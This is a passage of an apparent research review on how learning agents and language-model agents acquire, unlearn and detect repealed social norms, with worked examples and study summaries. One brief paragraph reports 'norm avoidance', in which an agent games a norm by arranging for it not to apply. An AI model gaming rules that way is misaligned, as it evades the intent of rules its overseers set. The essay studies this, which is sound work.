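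Broken rules can also do harm that the model leaves out. *The spreading of disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports six field experiments in which people who saw that others had broken one norm were more likely to break different ones. The model's scofflaws respond only to the bystander in front of them, so this effect is absent. If real group members are influenced by seeing rules broken, each additional arbitrary rule is another one they can see broken, which could weaken a group whose enforcement was sound.

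A newcomer that enforces only important rules would cause a different problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if many artificial agents that ignore arbitrary rules joined a human group, as self-driving cars are joining human drivers on the roads. They leave the question open, but the belief update suggests that people who assumed everyone enforces either all the rules or none would count the newcomers as non-punishers. These people might then leave the group, even though its important rules were enforced as well as before.

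### What members can see

The model also makes enforcement unusually easy to observe. Members see a signal that tells them about a bystander even if nobody breaks a rule. Köster and colleagues note that agents in models of this kind perceive violations directly, whereas their own agents had to learn to recognise them. Outside the model, people often find out whether their neighbours would punish a violation only when somebody commits one. They would then learn very little about enforcement from an arbitrary rule that everybody follows from habit. The berry-game agents, for example, showed restraint even when they were alone, so an onlooker would have been wrong to take it as a sign of active enforcement.

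Because the rules in the model are fixed and known to all, a bystander who fails to signal can only be a non-punisher. In *Legible Normativity*, a 2018 conference abstract, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield suggested that some norms help agents understand "what are the active rules in a community". The model supports this if "active" means enforced. It can't show that arbitrary rules help anyone find out which rules a group still has, because the group's members know that from the start.

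If rules could change, an unpunished breach of an arbitrary rule would be harder to interpret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that important rules are likely to vary only when there is some causal reason, while arbitrary ones can vary for any reason or none. They warn that an AI system that overlooks this difference will misjudge which rules it is likely to encounter in a new place. The same difference also means that arbitrary rules are the ones a group is most likely to have dropped. If the Awá stopped mocking the man with the bright feathers, they might have lost the will to enforce any of their rules, or they might only have stopped caring about feathers. A member who took every unpunished breach as a lapse in enforcement, as members in the model do, could leave a group that still protected its members from serious harm.

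## What happens when the rule changes after agents have learned the old one?

In the berry game and the model of punishers, the rules never changed. Other researchers have changed the rules, or the conditions that gave rise to them, while agents were still learning, and the agents generally earned good rewards afterward. How quickly a learner adjusts depends heavily on the kind of change. A learner that relies only on reward can learn a new ban after a few penalized attempts, but it can keep obeying a repealed ban for a very long time.

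### Learning a ban and unlearning it

The simplest reward learners keep a running estimate, $Q$, of what each act is worth. After every try, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward $r$ that it has just received:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. If $\alpha = 0.1$, each try closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and the new reward.

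A made-up example shows how this works when a group changes its rules. It uses the berry game's payoffs, in which a berry is worth 4 points and a sanction subtracts 35. Apart from occasional exploration, the learner eats the berry whenever it estimates that eating will earn more than zero points. Otherwise it walks past, which earns nothing.

Suppose the learner has eaten freely for a long time, so that $Q = 4$. The group then bans the berry and punishes every violation. Each bite now brings $4 - 35 = -31$ points. The first bite lowers the estimate to 0.5 and the second to −2.65, so the learner stops eating after two tries.

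Now suppose that the ban has lasted long enough for the estimate to settle at −31, and the group repeals it. Each bite brings 4 points again, but the estimate has much further to travel. After $n$ bites it is

$$Q_n = 4 - 35 \times 0.9^n,$$

which is still slightly negative after 20 bites and first becomes positive after 21.

The learner also bites far less often by the time of the repeal. When the ban was new, it ate the berry at every opportunity, so two bites took two opportunities. Now it eats the berry only when it experiments. If it experiments at 1 per cent of its opportunities, 21 bites will take about 2,100 opportunities.

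Being slow to notice the repeal is expensive. The learner loses 70 points in sanctions while it finds out about the ban, but it then passes up more than 2,000 harmless berries after the repeal, which would have been worth over 8,000 points. (It would lose much less in a place with plenty of other food.)

Harsher sanctions make the difference larger. If a sanction takes away 70 points, the learner learns the ban after one bite but needs 28 bites to unlearn it. A newer ban takes fewer bites to unlearn. If the group lifts the ban right after the learner's second bite, the estimate has fallen only to −2.65, and five bites bring it back above zero.

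With a higher learning rate, the learner would unlearn the old ban faster, but chance would also mislead it more easily. With $\alpha = 0.6$, three bites are enough to unlearn the ban. But if enforcers normally catch nine eaters in ten, three unpunished bites in a row will also persuade this learner to start eating a berry that the group still forbids. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it would take about 20 in a row.

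More frequent experiments would reveal a repeal sooner, but while the ban stands, every experiment is a violation.

Groups often replace one rule with another, which combines a new ban with a repeal. If a group stops forbidding red berries and starts forbidding blue ones, the learner will soon avoid the blue berries but will also keep avoiding the red, because nobody punishes it for leaving them alone. An experimenter who counted only violations would conclude that the learner had adapted perfectly.

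### A right of way that follows the traffic

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, simulate a crossroads where nobody tells the vehicles which one has the right of way. When two vehicles are about to enter the same square, each must go or stop. If both go, they collide and lose 6 points each. If only one goes, it gains 5 points, while the other loses more points the longer it has waited, up to 6.

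The vehicles form their own rules from these encounters. Each sees the squares to its left, in front and to its right. The first time it meets a conflict, it records what it sees and attaches a neutral label, "may go". It keeps one estimate for going in that situation and another for stopping, and updates them by the formula above with $\alpha = 0.2$. The label becomes an obligation to go if going proves better, or a prohibition on going if stopping proves better.

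At first the vehicles choose almost at random. The chance of a random choice after $m$ encounters with the same situation is $e^{-0.05m}$, which drops below 1 per cent after 93 encounters. Vehicles also pass their estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so the estimates are not lost when a vehicle leaves the crossroads.

When both roads were equally busy, the north–south vehicles got the right of way in 508 of 1,000 runs and the east–west vehicles in 492. Either rule prevents collisions, and which one emerged depended on chance. When the north–south road carried 30 per cent more traffic, the east–west vehicles learned to stop. The estimates took about 25,000 time steps to settle.

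After step 44,000, the researchers reversed the traffic so that the east–west road was the busier one. By about step 50,000, the vehicles had reversed their rule, and the north–south vehicles were stopping. They adapted in roughly 6,000 steps, about a quarter of the time they had needed to learn the first rule.

In this experiment, the environment changed and the rule changed in response. The payoff formula stayed the same, and nobody repealed the old rule or announced a new one. There were also no sanctions in the ordinary sense, since a driver who goes when they should stop is harmed by the crash itself, which harms the other driver just as much.

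Unlike the berry-eater, the vehicles probably avoided getting stuck on the old rule because they kept performing the act whose value had changed. East–west vehicles were stopping all the time. Once their road filled up, longer waits would have made stopping less rewarding, so their estimate of its value could fall without any experimenting. A learner that keeps avoiding a berry after the rule against it is repealed gets no such feedback, because walking past the berry is worth nothing both before and after the repeal.

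Mashayekhi and colleagues think the vehicles adapted faster the second time because they had already "developed a notion of norms". A simpler explanation is that the vehicles started with no records and acted mostly at random. By the time of the reversal, they had done most of their experimenting and only needed to change which of two estimates was higher. If they had learned something general about rules changing, they would probably adapt faster with each further reversal. But the researchers expected that vehicles facing repeated reversals would still adapt, but might take longer to settle.

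In another experiment, the researchers changed the agents but not the traffic. At step 40,000, they introduced a penalty they call guilt, which a vehicle with the right of way incurs if it goes ahead of another whose accumulated costs are more than 4 points higher than its own. By about step 51,000, southbound vehicles had learned to give way in such cases, in effect adding an exception to their rule. With the penalty, 425 vehicles waited the maximum of six steps, compared with 650 without it.

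### Switching moral judges on and off

Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, changed the rules themselves. Their learning agents decide how much energy buildings on a small local grid use, buy or sell. Other programs, called judges, assess these decisions using explicit rules written by human designers, and each judge represents one moral value. The affordability judge, for example, gives a poor assessment when a building pays too much for its energy.

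A learner receives only one number, usually the average of the judges' marks, and never sees these rules. The designers can therefore add or repeal a rule by switching a judge on or off, and the only change for the learner is that the same decision now earns a different reward.

Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), compares three schedules. The four values are: affordability; environmental sustainability, which discourages trade with the national grid; inclusiveness, which calls for similar levels of comfort across buildings; and security of supply, which calls for each building to meet its own needs.

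| Steps | All at once | Staged introduction | Gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2,000 | All four judges | Affordability only | All four judges |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | All four judges | Sustainability added | Sustainability removed |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | All four judges | Inclusiveness added | Inclusiveness removed |
| After 6,000 | All four judges | Security of supply added | Affordability only |

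The thesis tests two kinds of judge. With the one that weighs arguments for and against each decision, learners scored above 0.9 out of 1 on all three schedules. Introducing the four values in stages evidently did no great harm, but the scores can't show whether it was a better way to teach them.

Each learner's score is its average reward from whichever judges were active at the time, which can skew the comparison between staged and simultaneous teaching. Under staged introduction, only the affordability judge was active for the first 2,000 steps, and affordability seems to be an easy value to learn. In tests of the other kind of judge, which uses logical rules, learners scored nearly 1 when affordability was the only value and about 0.5 when inclusiveness was. A fairer comparison would use only the rewards from after step 6,000, when all four judges were active for both groups.

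The high scores under gradual removal are even harder to interpret. When a judge is removed, the conduct it rewarded doesn't start to earn bad marks. A learner that had satisfied all four judges could carry on as before and still satisfy the one that remained, much like the learner that went on avoiding red berries. It would have some reason to change, though, because the values conflict. Chaput, Duval and colleagues write in *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique*, a French version of the 2021 paper, that every action in the simulation breaks at least one moral rule. Finding out whether learners took advantage of a repeal would require checking the marks that the absent judge would have given them.

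A single average can also hide the loss of an earlier rule. During staged introduction, the affordability judge stays on, so learners still get feedback on the first value they were taught. But that judge's share of the reward falls from all of it to a quarter. A learner's affordability score could drop from 1 to 0.6 and its average would still be 0.9 if it scored 1 on the other three values. A single figure for a whole run doesn't show the recovery time either, meaning how long rewards stayed low after each switch.

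Chaput argues that removing one value and adding another amounts to updating a value, so learners that can handle both changes should be able to follow a society's changing morals. This is plausible, but each of his schedules only adds judges or only removes them, so no learner had to give up one value and adopt another in the same run. An old habit would be most likely to interfere in that situation.

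### Changing the reward directly

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) uses the same kind of electricity grid, but without the judges. It changes the reward formula to represent a change in society's morals. For the first 2,000 steps, learners are rewarded for limiting over-consumption. After that, the reward averages their performance on this aim and on equity between buildings. A harder version also adds the occupants' comfort after step 6,000.

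The researchers kept the agents' learning rate and amount of random variation constant throughout, so that the agents would never stop exploring. Many reinforcement learners experiment less as training goes on, which helps them perfect one way of behaving but makes them worse at discovering a change.

One of their two algorithms, QSOM, sorts situations and actions into a small number of types and keeps an estimate for each combination. The researchers compared it with DDPG, a well-known method that uses neural networks. These are the average scores on a grid of 100 buildings with the same pattern of demand every day:

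| Reward | QSOM | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Over-consumption throughout | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Equity throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One change | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Two changes | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The algorithms did equally well when the reward was fixed on either aim, but QSOM did better when the reward changed. This suggests that a learner's design affects how well it adapts, but it isn't conclusive. The later rewards combine several aims as well as changing, and QSOM also led, though by less, on a fixed reward that combined over-consumption with comfort (0.88 against 0.84). The study had no comparison group that received the average of over-consumption and equity from the first step. Chaput and colleagues also chose every algorithm's settings by testing them on the version with two changes, so the settings suited the changes the learners would meet.

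A rule change can even raise a learner's score. On the same grid, the second algorithm, QDSOM, scored 0.70 when it had to limit over-consumption throughout, but 0.83 when the rule changed once and 0.84 when it changed twice. QDSOM scored 0.99 when equity was the only aim, so adding equity to the reward made high scores easier to get. These scores are again averages over whole runs, so they don't show how long recovery took.

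After each try, both new algorithms also adjust their estimates for similar situations and actions, though by less than the estimate for the case they tried. This should help when a rule changes everywhere, since the learner needn't rediscover the change case by case. It could mislead the learner when a group makes a narrow exception, such as letting starving members eat the berry, because the learner may also raise its estimate for eating the berry when merely hungry.

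### Learners that keep explicit rules

An agent can change its rules much faster if it stores them separately from its estimates. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a learner supervised by a moral judge, which can be a person or a group of people. When the agent violates an obligation, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. The agent adds this to its rules if it is new, and adjusts their order of priority. Its reasoning will then agree with the judge's correction in any later situation with the same morally relevant facts, so one correction can replace many tries with unpleasant results.

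Bans would still be easier to teach than repeals. The judge corrects an agent only when it has violated an obligation, and an agent that obeys a repealed rule usually violates nothing. It would therefore keep following the rule until the rule conflicted with something it now had to do.

In Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, an agent extracts rules from the behaviour of shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If the agent has only seen shoppers do one thing in a given situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it then sees another shopper do something different, it treats both actions as permitted. It assumes anything it hasn't seen is forbidden.

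This method assumes that all the shoppers follow the same norms. Suppose the supermarket used to require customers to take a basket and now requires them to take a trolley. An agent that had watched customers before and after the change would conclude that either was fine, which was never the rule. The agent also takes only permitted actions while it practises shopping. This keeps it from violating norms during training, but it also means the agent could never discover by experiment that the shop had lifted a ban. It would have to see a customer do what used to be forbidden.

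### Why successful relearning isn't enough

Scheutz and Little object that reinforcement learners "never abstract any normative principles", and so can't reason about norms or use them to justify what they do. In the berry example, the learner's estimate depends only on its starting value and the rewards received since, so 21 unpunished bites take it from −31 to 0.17 whether the rule was repealed or enforcement lapsed.

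The learner could return to eating the berry even if the rule and its enforcement stayed the same. If the berry became nourishing enough to be worth 39 points, and the group still punished every violation, each bite would bring $39 - 35 = 4$ points. The learner would again come round to eating the berry after 21 bites. To an observer, it would look as though the learner had noticed a repeal, but it would actually have learned that eating the berry brings a net gain despite the punishment.

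If enforcement returns, the learner's estimate may by then have risen back to 4, its value before the group first imposed the ban. The learner would then have to relearn the ban from the beginning, through two more sanctions, although the rule had been in force the whole time.

More elaborate learners have more information than a single estimate, but good results after a rule change don't show that they use it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that training with penalties doesn't guarantee exactly what a system has learned. He also studies what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games a norm, for instance by creating a situation where the norm no longer applies. The agent then escapes the penalty just as it would if the norm had been repealed, so a fall in the number of penalties wouldn't show whether the cause was avoidance or repeal.

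A neural network might still learn to use clues that accompany a real revision, such as the missing colour change after a repeal in the berry game. An experimenter could test this by letting an agent watch others eat the berry unpunished, with the colour change in some trials and without it in others. An agent that recognised the repeal should start eating the berry only when the colour change was missing, and before it had earned any reward from doing so.

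## How could an observer tell a repealed rule from a broken one?

A learner that relies on its own rewards has to break a rule to find out whether it still holds. Watching other agents is less risky, since an observer can see who does the forbidden thing, how often they do it and how their neighbours react. Researchers have built agents that learn rules by watching, some from the sanctions they see and others from the acts that everybody seems to avoid. In the two main studies, nobody repealed a rule while the agents were watching, but the methods show what evidence an observer would need.

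### Learning from public sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes games in which an agent can punish a neighbour within range by zapping it with a beam, and every agent has access to a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has the chance to zap another, the record shows what the first agent could see and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.

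Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single image of the scene whether the group would disapprove of the agent in view. Agents earn $\alpha$ points for zapping somebody when the classifier's output is at least 0.5, and lose $\beta$ points when it is lower. Not zapping earns and loses nothing. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, the program specified which acts were forbidden. Here, an act becomes a violation only because the group has punished similar acts before.

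The researchers tested these agents in two games. In one, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and a colour grows back faster the more widely it is planted. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and tend to turn grey when they only eat, so an observer can often identify a free-rider from one image.

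Over 20 runs of the planting game, agents with classifiers came closer to agreeing on a colour than agents without them, and they earned more even with the cost of punishments subtracted. They also did better over ten runs of the cleaning game. They fired at least as many zaps as the other agents, so the gain must have come from how they used the zaps. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of their members preferred, because chance patterns of planting and punishing early in training had led the classifiers to classify blue as approved.

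Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers partway through each run. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They couldn't establish why but suggested two possible reasons. Agents may have started to cooperate while their neighbours were still firing at random, so that the classifiers learned to recommend punishing cooperators. Or the classifiers may have suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier. Once violations stop, the record contains no new examples of them, and the network may no longer classify them as behaviour the group disapproves of.

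If forgetting is the reason, it creates a problem for any learner facing revised rules. A ban that everyone obeys produces no sanctions, and neither does a ban that the group has repealed. An agent with a frozen classifier remembers the obeyed ban but can't drop the repealed one, so it would keep earning a bonus for punishing people under the old rule. An agent whose classifier keeps learning could follow a revision, but it might also forget a rule that is still in force because everyone obeys it.

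A classifier that keeps learning might cope better with a lapse of enforcement because its training formula gives equal weight to zaps and to held fire, although held fire is far more common. An output above 0.5 therefore means that a scene is more typical of zaps than of held fire, even though a zap may still be unlikely. If the group started punishing every kind of violation half as often, the remaining zaps would still come from the same kinds of scenes, so the classifier's labels should barely change. If the group repealed one ban, only scenes of that act would stop being typical of zaps. The researchers didn't test this inference from the formula, and it fails if the zaps stop altogether.

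### Learning from restraint

People who obey a rule also provide evidence of it. *NormGym* (2026) is a grid world in which a newcomer has to work out a hidden rule from compliant behaviour and public sanctions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) used no sanctions. Its agents start with a list of candidate rules and work out which would best explain others' behaviour.

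They call the setting a norm-augmented Markov game. It adds to an ordinary Markov game each agent's beliefs about which rules everybody follows, and a cost that the agent attaches to breaking them. A rule $\nu$ is a function that takes an agent's history $h$ and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Written for single rules, agent $i$'s reward becomes

$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

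where $R_i$ is its ordinary reward, $P_i(\nu)$ is the probability it gives to the rule and $C_i(\nu)$ is the cost of breaking it. The agents comply because the designers gave them this cost, and they need no fear of punishment.

Each agent assumes that the others know the rules and mostly follow them while pursuing their own rewards. When it sees somebody take action $a$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

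$$P(\nu \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu), \qquad P(a \mid \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(a)}.$$

Here $Q^{\nu}(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone who follows the rule. When an agent passes up something valuable, such as a ripe apple, that is evidence of a rule against taking it.

Suppose an apple is worth one point, breaking the rule loses one point, and an agent can only eat or walk on. Without the rule, the agent eats 73 per cent of the time. With the rule, eating and walking on both score zero, so it eats half the time. Each agent that walks on therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by $0.50/0.27$, or about 1.86. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner starts with a probability of 5 per cent for each candidate rule and obeys a rule once its probability reaches 95 per cent. In this simplified case, the learner would reach that threshold after ten agents walked past the apple.

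In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps in a world with apple orchards and a river that gradually became polluted. The experienced agents followed five rules, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The learner had 68 candidate rules. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real ones on average, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules it inferred were real.

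Two of the learner's mistakes bear on repeals. One of the five rules required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them, and the learner often took missing payments as a sign that the rule didn't exist. At the end, its average confidence in the rule was only 0.4. The learner also came to believe that moving was banned whenever the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so the learner never saw anybody break this imaginary rule.

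The method assumes that the same rules hold throughout, so old observations count as much as new ones. Suppose 100 agents walk past the apple in the simplified case and the group then lifts the ban. The learner would have to see 148 apples eaten in a row before its belief in the ban fell below 95 per cent again.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether rules survive when a community's members change. Each of six agents lived for a fixed number of steps, and when one died, a newborn that knew none of the rules replaced it. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties faded even when they lived for 600. A newborn could learn the duties of its role only from the few agents that shared that role. The researchers also suspect that agents often abandoned a duty halfway because they chose which rules to follow afresh every ten steps, which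 left others less to learn from. The duties disappeared although nobody had repealed them and every agent was motivated to follow the rules it believed in.

In their closing discussion, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that these agents only learn and comply with existing norms. People also decide when a norm is worth following, judge whether others are applying it fairly, and adapt it to new circumstances. Since working out the ideal norm every time would take a lot of effort, they suggest, but did not build, agents that follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and make new rules by agreement when that is feasible and worthwhile.

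### When the punishers leave

Some agents do drop old rules, but they can drop them for the wrong reason. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, simulated visitors to four parks who infer bans on littering and eating from the sanctions they observe. Fifty agents moved between the parks, including a few that each punished either littering or eating. In one park, the agent that punished eating left at about step 440, and the one that punished littering left at about step 463. By step 560, nobody in that park recognised either ban. Some agents who knew the bans had moved away, and the newcomers who replaced them had never seen a sanction. Others had rechecked their evidence and dropped the bans. When an agent that punished eating arrived at step 944, visitors began to infer that ban again.

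Savarimuthu and colleagues describe this as a change of norms. The only record of the rules in their model is what the punishers do, so a lapse and a repeal are the same event.

The visitors also look for new evidence less often when nothing changes. They start by checking every five steps, and once they seem to have found all the norms, they lengthen the interval by five steps at a time. This saves computation, but a visitor to a park with a long history of stable rules would be slow to notice a revision.

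Some visitors could remember a park's norms and, on returning, ask another agent whether they still held. On average, 77 per cent of agents identified the norms when they had this kind of memory, compared with 47 per cent when they didn't. Asking could also help an observer recognise a lapse in enforcement, if the answers reflected what people thought was allowed. If a visitor said that littering was still wrong in a park where nobody punished it, that would suggest the rule still existed but was no longer enforced.

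### Weighing a repeal against a violation

An observer can tell a repeal from a violation only by comparing how well each explains what it sees. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, do something close to this. For each candidate norm $H$, their method keeps the odds that the norm is in force, compared with the hypothesis $H_\emptyset$ that there are no norms at all. After each observation $D$, it updates the odds:

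$$O(H \mid D) = O(H) \times \frac{p(D \mid H)}{p(D \mid H_\emptyset)}.$$

The same arithmetic can compare a ban the group has repealed with one still in force. The figures in the following example are invented.

| Chance that... | Ban in force | Ban repealed |
|---|---|---|
| an agent eats the berry when it can | 5% | 50% |
| others sanction an agent that eats | 80% | 2% |
| an opportunity leads to an unsanctioned meal | 1% | 49% |
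| an opportunity leads to a sanctioned meal | 4% | 1% |

The 2 per cent allows for neighbours who haven't heard of the repeal or who punish by mistake.

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 99) that the group has repealed the ban. An unsanctioned meal is 49 times as likely after a repeal, so seeing one changes the odds to 49 to 99 and the probability of a repeal to about 33 per cent. A second unsanctioned meal raises it to about 96 per cent. If the first meal had instead drawn a sanction, the probability would have fallen to about 0.25 per cent.

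The factor of 49 multiplies two ratios. Eating is ten times as common after a repeal, and an eater is 4.9 times as likely to escape punishment, so the missing sanction is the weaker part of the evidence. Just after a repeal, members may go on avoiding the berry out of habit, which makes the repeal hard to detect until their behaviour changes. If they still ate it at only 5 per cent of opportunities, one unsanctioned meal should raise the probability of a repeal to about 5 per cent, and two should raise it to about 20 per cent.

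The observer also has to count the times when an agent passes up the berry. Each one multiplies the odds of a repeal by $0.50/0.95$, or about 0.53, and six of them cancel out the evidence from one unsanctioned meal. Two unsanctioned meals in a row are strong evidence of a repeal, but the observer should expect two in 200 opportunities even while the ban is in force.

### Adding a lapse of enforcement

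So far the observer has ignored lapses of enforcement. Suppose that a lapse and a repeal each have an initial probability of 1 per cent and the same effects. In either case, agents eat half the time and eaters are punished 2 per cent of the time. After two unpunished meals, the probabilities are 49 per cent for a repeal, 49 per cent for a lapse and 2 per cent for a ban that people still enforce. Further unpunished meals won't help the observer tell a repeal from a lapse.

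The observer can tell a repeal from a general lapse in enforcement by watching what happens when somebody breaks a different rule, such as a ban on theft. The group's members should still punish 80 per cent of thefts if they have repealed only the berry ban, but only 2 per cent if enforcement has lapsed in general. Seeing one thief punished therefore favours a repeal over a lapse by 40 to 1. In the example, it raises the probability of a repeal to about 94 per cent and lowers that of a lapse to about 2 per cent. Seeing a theft go unpunished favours a lapse by only 4.9 to 1.

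The 40 to 1 ratio compares reactions to a theft that has already happened. If a lapse also made theft ten times as common, the theft itself would be evidence of a lapse, and the overall ratio would fall to 4 to 1.

The test also works only if a lapse affects every rule. Members who merely grew tired of punishing berry-eaters would still punish thieves, and the observer would wrongly conclude that they had repealed the berry ban. Comparing the ban with a rule that people treat similarly, such as another food taboo, would work better. Goerg and colleagues' experiments on rule-breaking are consistent with this, since seeing one rule broken affected people's conduct most on similar tasks.

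This kind of evidence should be easier to find in a group that enforces many arbitrary rules. At the violation and punishment rates in the table, an observer has a 4 per cent chance of seeing a punished violation if people have one opportunity to break one other rule, and about a 56 per cent chance if they have one opportunity to break each of 20 other rules. Somebody has to break the rules occasionally, but if most of those rules are arbitrary, the extra violations do little direct harm. The benefit of having many rules is an inference from this arithmetic. The simulations of groups with many arbitrary rules couldn't test it because their rules never changed.

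### What could mislead the observer

The calculation assumes that the observer sees every sanction. If half of them are hidden, a meal with no visible sanction is only 16.5 times as likely after a repeal as without one, and the first such meal should raise the probability of a repeal to 14 per cent instead of 33. Cranefield and colleagues' model partly allows for such gaps. It includes separate probabilities that somebody notices a violation, that they sanction it once they have noticed, and that an agent is punished for reasons unrelated to any norm. In Vinitsky and colleagues' cleaning game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves earned more than agents with no classifier, but less than those with the public record.

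Human sanctions can be hard to see. At the start of an experiment by Désilets and colleagues, participants chose to do nothing after 73 per cent of norm violations, gossip after 12 per cent, avoid the offender after 5 per cent, and make a derogatory remark after 10 per cent. Only the remark would be obvious to an onlooker at the time. If visible sanctions followed 10 per cent of violations, the lack of one would favour a repeal by only $0.98/0.90$, or about 1.09 to 1.

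The same experiment suggests that people can learn about enforcement without changing their minds about the rules. Among participants who had watched others respond mostly with gossip, the estimated chance of choosing gossip rose from 2.6 to 6.0 per cent. Participants' ratings of how inappropriate the violations were didn't change overall, though they rose slightly for violations that a participant had first ignored and later chose to punish. Participants saw others punish more than they did themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep believing in a rule as its enforcement faded.

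An exception for starving members could also mislead the observer in the example. After seeing two starving agents eat unpunished, it would conclude that the ban had been repealed. It could avoid this mistake by treating the exception as a separate hypothesis and waiting to see how the group reacts when a well-fed agent eats. But every condition an exception might depend on adds to the list of hypotheses. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan kept their list to 68 by limiting how many conditions a rule could have.

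Violators who act together cause a different error. The calculation treats each meal as independent evidence, but two friends may have agreed to eat while the enforcers were away. Their two meals are then little more evidence than one, and the probability of a repeal should stay near 33 per cent instead of rising to 96. Agents that run the same program could mislead an observer without any agreement, because a flaw in the program would make them all break the rule at once. A group of violators could also make the rule look repealed by breaking it openly and never punishing one another.

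The result also depends heavily on how likely the observer thought a repeal was to begin with:

| Initial probability of repeal | After one unsanctioned meal | After two | After one sanctioned meal instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 71% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 33% | 96% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 84% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

A newcomer has little basis for choosing between these starting points, because it doesn't know how often the group revises its rules. The initial probability also covers only repeals that happened before the observer began watching. Over a longer period, the observer would have to allow for a repeal between any two observations. If it gives a repeal no chance, no number of unpunished meals will convince it that one happened. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner is in this position, since it can conclude that a rule never existed but can't represent a rule that used to exist.

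## Do language-model agents pick up unfamiliar or changed rules from a community?

Two studies from 2026 put language models in the position of a newcomer to a community, and both found them poor at working out a rule for themselves. Language models should be better equipped for this than some of the observers described so far, which could only choose among rules that a programmer had listed. A language model can write down its own guess about a rule in ordinary words and revise it as soon as new evidence enters its context, without retraining. That should also help it keep up when a community's customs change, but both studies kept the rule fixed while the model learned it. They therefore test how a newcomer adapts, not how an established member copes with a revision.

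### A café with a hidden rule

In *NormGym*, a language model controls one customer in a simulated café. The customer must complete a task, such as ordering at the counter or taking a seat, and then leave. Simple scripted programs control up to nine other customers. Everybody is subject to one hidden rule, out of 50 that the researchers wrote. One rule requires everyone to leave by the left door. Others allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require the queue to zigzag away from the counter, or make customers in orange shirts sit at the top left. The rules are arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by remembering real-world etiquette.

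Agents can break the rule, but one that does loses 20 points and is marked for one step with a red X that the others can see. The penalty equals the most an agent can earn from its task, which pays 10 points for each of two goals.

The model has 200 steps in the café to learn the rule. At each step it sees a picture of the room, chooses a move and writes down its current guess about the rule. At least one of the other customers doesn't know the rule and breaks it, so the model can observe violations. The researchers then freeze the model's last guess and test it in new episodes, half of them in the café and half in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They designed every test so that the shortest route to the goals would break the rule. A model passes only if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

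| Model | Passed in the café | Passed in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller models passed between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the café tests.

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always carry out an unfamiliar rule once it knew it, but had much more trouble inferring one. It failed about 9 per cent of the café tests when it knew the rule and 56 per cent when it had to infer it. The gap was widest for the queueing rules, where it passed 91.7 per cent of the tests when told the rule and 20.8 per cent when not.

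People had a higher pass rate, 88 per cent, but this counts only the best performance on each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a sample of 25, so on average four people tried each rule. If each person had a 41 per cent chance of passing, at least one of the four would pass on about 88 per cent of the rules. The result shows that people can solve most of these rules, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

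The researchers also trained separate reinforcement learners from scratch for each rule, for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of two designs reached all its goals in the café but passed only 6.7 per cent of the tests, because it kept breaking the rules. With penalties, it passed 8.0 per cent and reached only about a tenth of its goals. It waited, which reliably avoids penalties, on 55 per cent of its steps, and did nothing else in about a fifth of the episodes.

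### What evidence changes a model's guess

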